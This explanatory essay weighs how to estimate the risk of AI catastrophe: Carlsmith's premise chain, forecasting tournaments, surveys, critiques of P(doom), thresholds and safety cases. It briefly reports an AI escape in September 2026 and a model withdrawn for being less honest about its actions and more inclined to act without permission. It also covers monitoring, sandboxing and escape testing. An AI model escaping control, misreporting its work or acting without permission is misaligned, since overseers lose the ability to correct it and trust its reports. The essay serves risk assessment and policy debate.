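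The size of the target also matters only to the extent that developers aim badly. Most directions in which you could launch a rocket miss the Moon, but the Apollo crews reached it because engineers aimed carefully and corrected the course on the way. Similarly, if developers gave a superintelligence good goals and knew that they had succeeded, we could predict a good end state as confidently as a bad one. Bostrom's track hypothesis depends on this.

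*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* disputes the common view that outcomes are all-or-nothing and depend only on whether AI has the right goals. If outcomes can be partly good, one that falls slightly short of our aims may still be much better than extinction.

A better reason to expect failure to be easier to predict is that some failures are permanent, while most successes have to be repeated. If the chance of an irreversible loss of control were 1 percent a year, we would probably get through any given year, but the chance of a loss at some point in a century would be 63 percent. This asymmetry disappears if the yearly risk falls quickly enough, as it might if people learned how to build AI systems they could trust.

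### Many paths and many steps

Another argument for predictability is that an outcome can be likely even if each route to it is unlikely. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, compare an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes and the emergence of markets, which can come about in several ways and gather momentum once they begin. They cite research by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman to show that people tend to underestimate how likely such outcomes are.

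The same research found that people overestimate how likely an outcome is when it requires a series of steps to all succeed. An intelligence explosion could happen through several paths, and each path is a chain of uncertain steps.

Suppose there are five paths to some outcome. Each needs four steps, and each step has a 60 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of completing any one path is 0.6⁴, or 13 percent. If the paths are independent, the chance of completing at least one is

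$$1 - (1 - 0.6^4)^5 \approx 0.50$$

So five unlikely paths together make the outcome as likely as not. But the paths may have steps in common. For an intelligence explosion, every path needs AI that can do research with little human help, and every path fails if good ideas become hard to find too quickly. The more steps the paths share, the less it helps to have several of them:

| Steps that all five paths share | Chance of the outcome |
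|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 13% |

The result also depends heavily on the chance of each step. With no shared steps, it falls to 28 percent if each step has a 50 percent chance and rises to 75 percent if each has a 70 percent chance. Few people could say whether 50 or 70 percent is right for a step nobody has ever observed.

Muehlhauser and Salamon's examples have stronger evidence behind them than the case they are meant to support. Biologists know that eyes evolved many times in separate lineages, so they have evidence that the paths were different. We have no such record for intelligence explosions, and paths that look different may require the same difficult step under different names.

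### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to put a number on each step is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he estimates the chance that, by 2070, power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He splits the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

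| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation. | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still seem attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
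| Some systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage. | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses its power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reached his estimate of about 5 percent in 2021. By May 2022, he had raised it to more than 10 percent.

The great advantage of this method is that people can see where they disagree. Someone who thinks the first premise is now almost certain can raise its probability to 95 percent, which increases the total from 5.1 to 7.5 percent if nothing else changes. Thorstad's objections mostly concern the later premises, that agents will seek power and take it from everyone else.

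But the number of steps can influence the answer. Few people like to give a probability of 99 percent, even to something they hardly doubt, so an argument split into more steps tends to get a lower overall probability. Ten steps at 80 percent each multiply to about 11 percent. There is also more than one way to divide the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as a different list of claims, which includes an AI system's awareness of whether it is in training as a separate precondition.

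Carlsmith's total also isn't the probability that an intelligence explosion goes wrong, because he deliberately relies less than other writers on extremely fast progress or on AI that improves itself, and he leaves out other kinds of catastrophe. Critics can therefore lower his number by adding steps, and supporters can raise it by adding paths.

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, got a lower figure by allowing for uncertainty about the probabilities. When the probabilities of several steps are each uncertain by a large factor, multiplying them gives a wide range of possible risks, most of them small and a few very large. Bates calculated a best estimate of about 1.6 percent and concluded that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent. He argued that an ordinary average is misleading because the few large values dominate it.

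The choice of average can matter more than any of the steps. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the risk is 0.1 percent and a 50 percent chance that it is 20 percent. The ordinary average is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean, the square root of the two risks' product, is 1.4 percent. In the comments on the forum version of *Dissolving AI Risk*, a reader accepted the geometric mean as a reasonable default but thought Bates was far too confident in it, and Bates agreed that there is also a reasonable case for the ordinary average. The ordinary average is correct for estimating how likely a catastrophe is when we don't know which risk is the true one. Large values dominate it because most of the danger is in the cases where they are true.

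### Asking forecasters

We could ask people who know a lot about AI or have a good record of forecasting, instead of building an argument step by step. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people spent four months forecasting risks in four stages, with incentives to give reasons that would improve other people's forecasts. Some were experts on the risks, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars.

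The organisers hoped to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill. The two groups were supposed to talk, compete for prizes and converge on good predictions, but *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they mostly did not converge. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves, with a quarter giving 0.25 percent or less and another quarter giving 12 percent or more.

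Hardly anyone changed their mind after months of discussion, which suggests that the disagreement did not come from missing information. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI, so another round of discussion would probably not help much.

The forecasts ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute later found that the superforecasters had given AI about a 2 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts about 9 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI will improve, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about what happens afterwards.

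In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed many more people in less depth, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One group gave a median probability of 5 percent that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group gave a median of 10 percent that this would happen because people could not control AI systems. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but with so many respondents the difference probably came from the wording.

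All these estimates were made before 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face and the evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They are useful as a record of what people thought and why. They also measure different things. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070 and the tournament's to 2100, and Carlsmith would count a world in which people survive without any power as a catastrophe, though it would not count as extinction.

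### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore such estimates. They hold that a government must be able to justify restricting what people may do, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

One way to estimate the probability of a failure is to count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents. But nothing in the past is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. The blogger titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* makes the same point about extrapolating from deaths that AI has already caused. There are too few to establish a good trend. Any trend would probably suggest a tiny risk, but only from today's AI, not from the systems people are worried about.

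Another way to get a probability is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts because they have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls as size increases, which lets them estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any on record. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

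Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record is not enough reason to trust someone's estimate of a small risk, because a person can have a good record and still exaggerate such risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

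These numbers are so large because very few of the questions in that test concern rare events. A better test could use, say, 500 unrelated events that each have a one-in-a-million chance. Suppose the cautious forecaster gives each of them 1 percent. If those forecasts were right, about five of the events would happen, and the chance that none did would be less than 1 percent. When none happen, we have good evidence that the forecaster exaggerates. But we can't test whether someone who judges rare floods and bank failures well also judges the risk from AI well, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the lack of similar cases is the stronger one.

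Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Even people who understand the estimates correctly may disagree about how reassuring they are. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

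Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismisses Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that anyone can hold about any event. This reply mostly misses their argument, because they accept that people can give probabilities to unique events but deny that P(doom) estimates have enough support to justify restrictive laws.

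Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, gives a better defence of probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that they make people accountable because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. Probabilities can also complement scenarios and verbal predictions. An official who says that a catastrophe "could happen" can never be wrong, and nobody can tell whether they mean 1 percent or 40. But accountability works best when the outcome will be known soon, such as whether a model reaches a certain score. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of this type.

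The most damaging reply came from a reader commenting on the essay, who argued that if the risk is so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. That is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

Estimates of the risk from AI often leave unclear what they assume people will do. We can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it, but we can't assume that people do nothing about AI, because then there would be no AI. An estimate therefore has to specify what developers and governments will do. Otherwise, two people who give 2 and 20 percent may simply be imagining different responses. Conditional forecasts avoid this problem. For example, knowing how much the risk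 changes if companies wait 60 days between generations of AI would be more useful than a single probability of doom.

### What people can decide without a probability

Governments and companies have to make decisions before anyone settles these disputes. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that governments may commit themselves to measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected when the harm comes if they wait for conclusive evidence.

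Researchers call a situation deeply uncertain when the people involved can't agree on the probabilities or on how to calculate them. A sensible approach is to look for choices that do tolerably well across many futures. For example, The Straits Times reports that when OpenAI tested its defences after the September 2026 escape, its agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems, so finding it was worthwhile even if no AI would ever have tried to escape again.

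We can also check whether a disagreement about probability affects the decision at all. Suppose a precaution costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk of a disaster that would cost L. It is worth taking if the probability of the disaster is above

$$p^* = C/(fL)$$

If the precaution removes a tenth of the risk and costs one ten-thousandth as much as the disaster, the break-even probability p* is 0.1 percent. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the probability of human extinction from AI at 3 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, so both should support the precaution despite their disagreement about the risk. If the precaution costs ten times as much, p* rises to 1 percent and only the expert should support it.

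Both would probably agree on many precautions that require little sacrifice, but probably not on a ban on advanced AI. The method still requires people to agree on how much a precaution helps and how bad the disaster would be. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if someone regards extinction as almost infinitely bad, p* is nearly zero and almost any sacrifice seems justified.

#### Thresholds

Another option is to agree in advance on a sign of danger and on what to do when it appears. AI companies began to adopt such policies in 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm, including those useful for biological and chemical weapons.

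In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training and extended its strictest monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, after early evidence that the model might have reached the framework's critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI accepted the pause and the extra computing without having to estimate the chance that Astra would cause a catastrophe, or even to be sure that the model had reached the critical level.

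A comparison with an earlier model can serve the same purpose. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reports that in September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission. We can tell that the new model is worse in these respects without knowing how dangerous either one is.

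Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and those who expect danger early will want it lower. But people can argue about it before a particular product and a lot of money depend on the answer, and outsiders can later check whether the company kept its promise.

A threshold also needs something that people can measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) proposes shared thresholds for the whole industry, based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N words and the model gave the i-th word a probability of $p_i$ before seeing it, the perplexity is

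$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have one of 1. OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models.

Perplexity is easy to calculate and would not run out of hard tasks as METR's chart did. But we can't predict what a model will do from its perplexity. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would therefore use perplexity alongside other tests, and much of the difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities would return.

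#### Safety cases

In arguments about the probability of catastrophe, critics usually have to prove that AI is dangerous. A safety case moves the burden of proof to the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Industries where accidents can kill people have long used safety cases.

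On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI treats that as a distant goal. It acknowledges that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

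A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the procedure would work:

1. The team that wants to train the model explains how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it.
2. Somebody outside that team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the training run.
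4. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every run it affects.

In the forecasting tournament, people could ignore arguments they disliked. The dissenting report addresses this weakness well by making the team answer specific objections. The team also has a clear reason to find out whether its sandbox works, because the run can't go ahead otherwise.

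The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how OpenAI or its customers use the finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) partly fills this gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. OpenAI also wrote that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. Thezvi thought the September proposal would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out, but wasn't sure it would be enough.

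A safety case doesn't entirely avoid the need for a probability, because "safe enough" means the chance of disaster is acceptably low. Engineers can support that claim for a nuclear reactor with records of how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers have no such records for a new model's goals, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to estimates of doom applies equally to a company's estimate that its model is safe. Developers have better evidence when they argue that a model can't reach the internet, since they can test this by having other models try. Even then, they may miss a route that a more capable model would find.

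The leaders with the veto also work for the company whose training run they would be stopping. OpenAI's guidelines would give auditors enough access to check whether the safety case is valid, and that access may be a more important protection than the veto.
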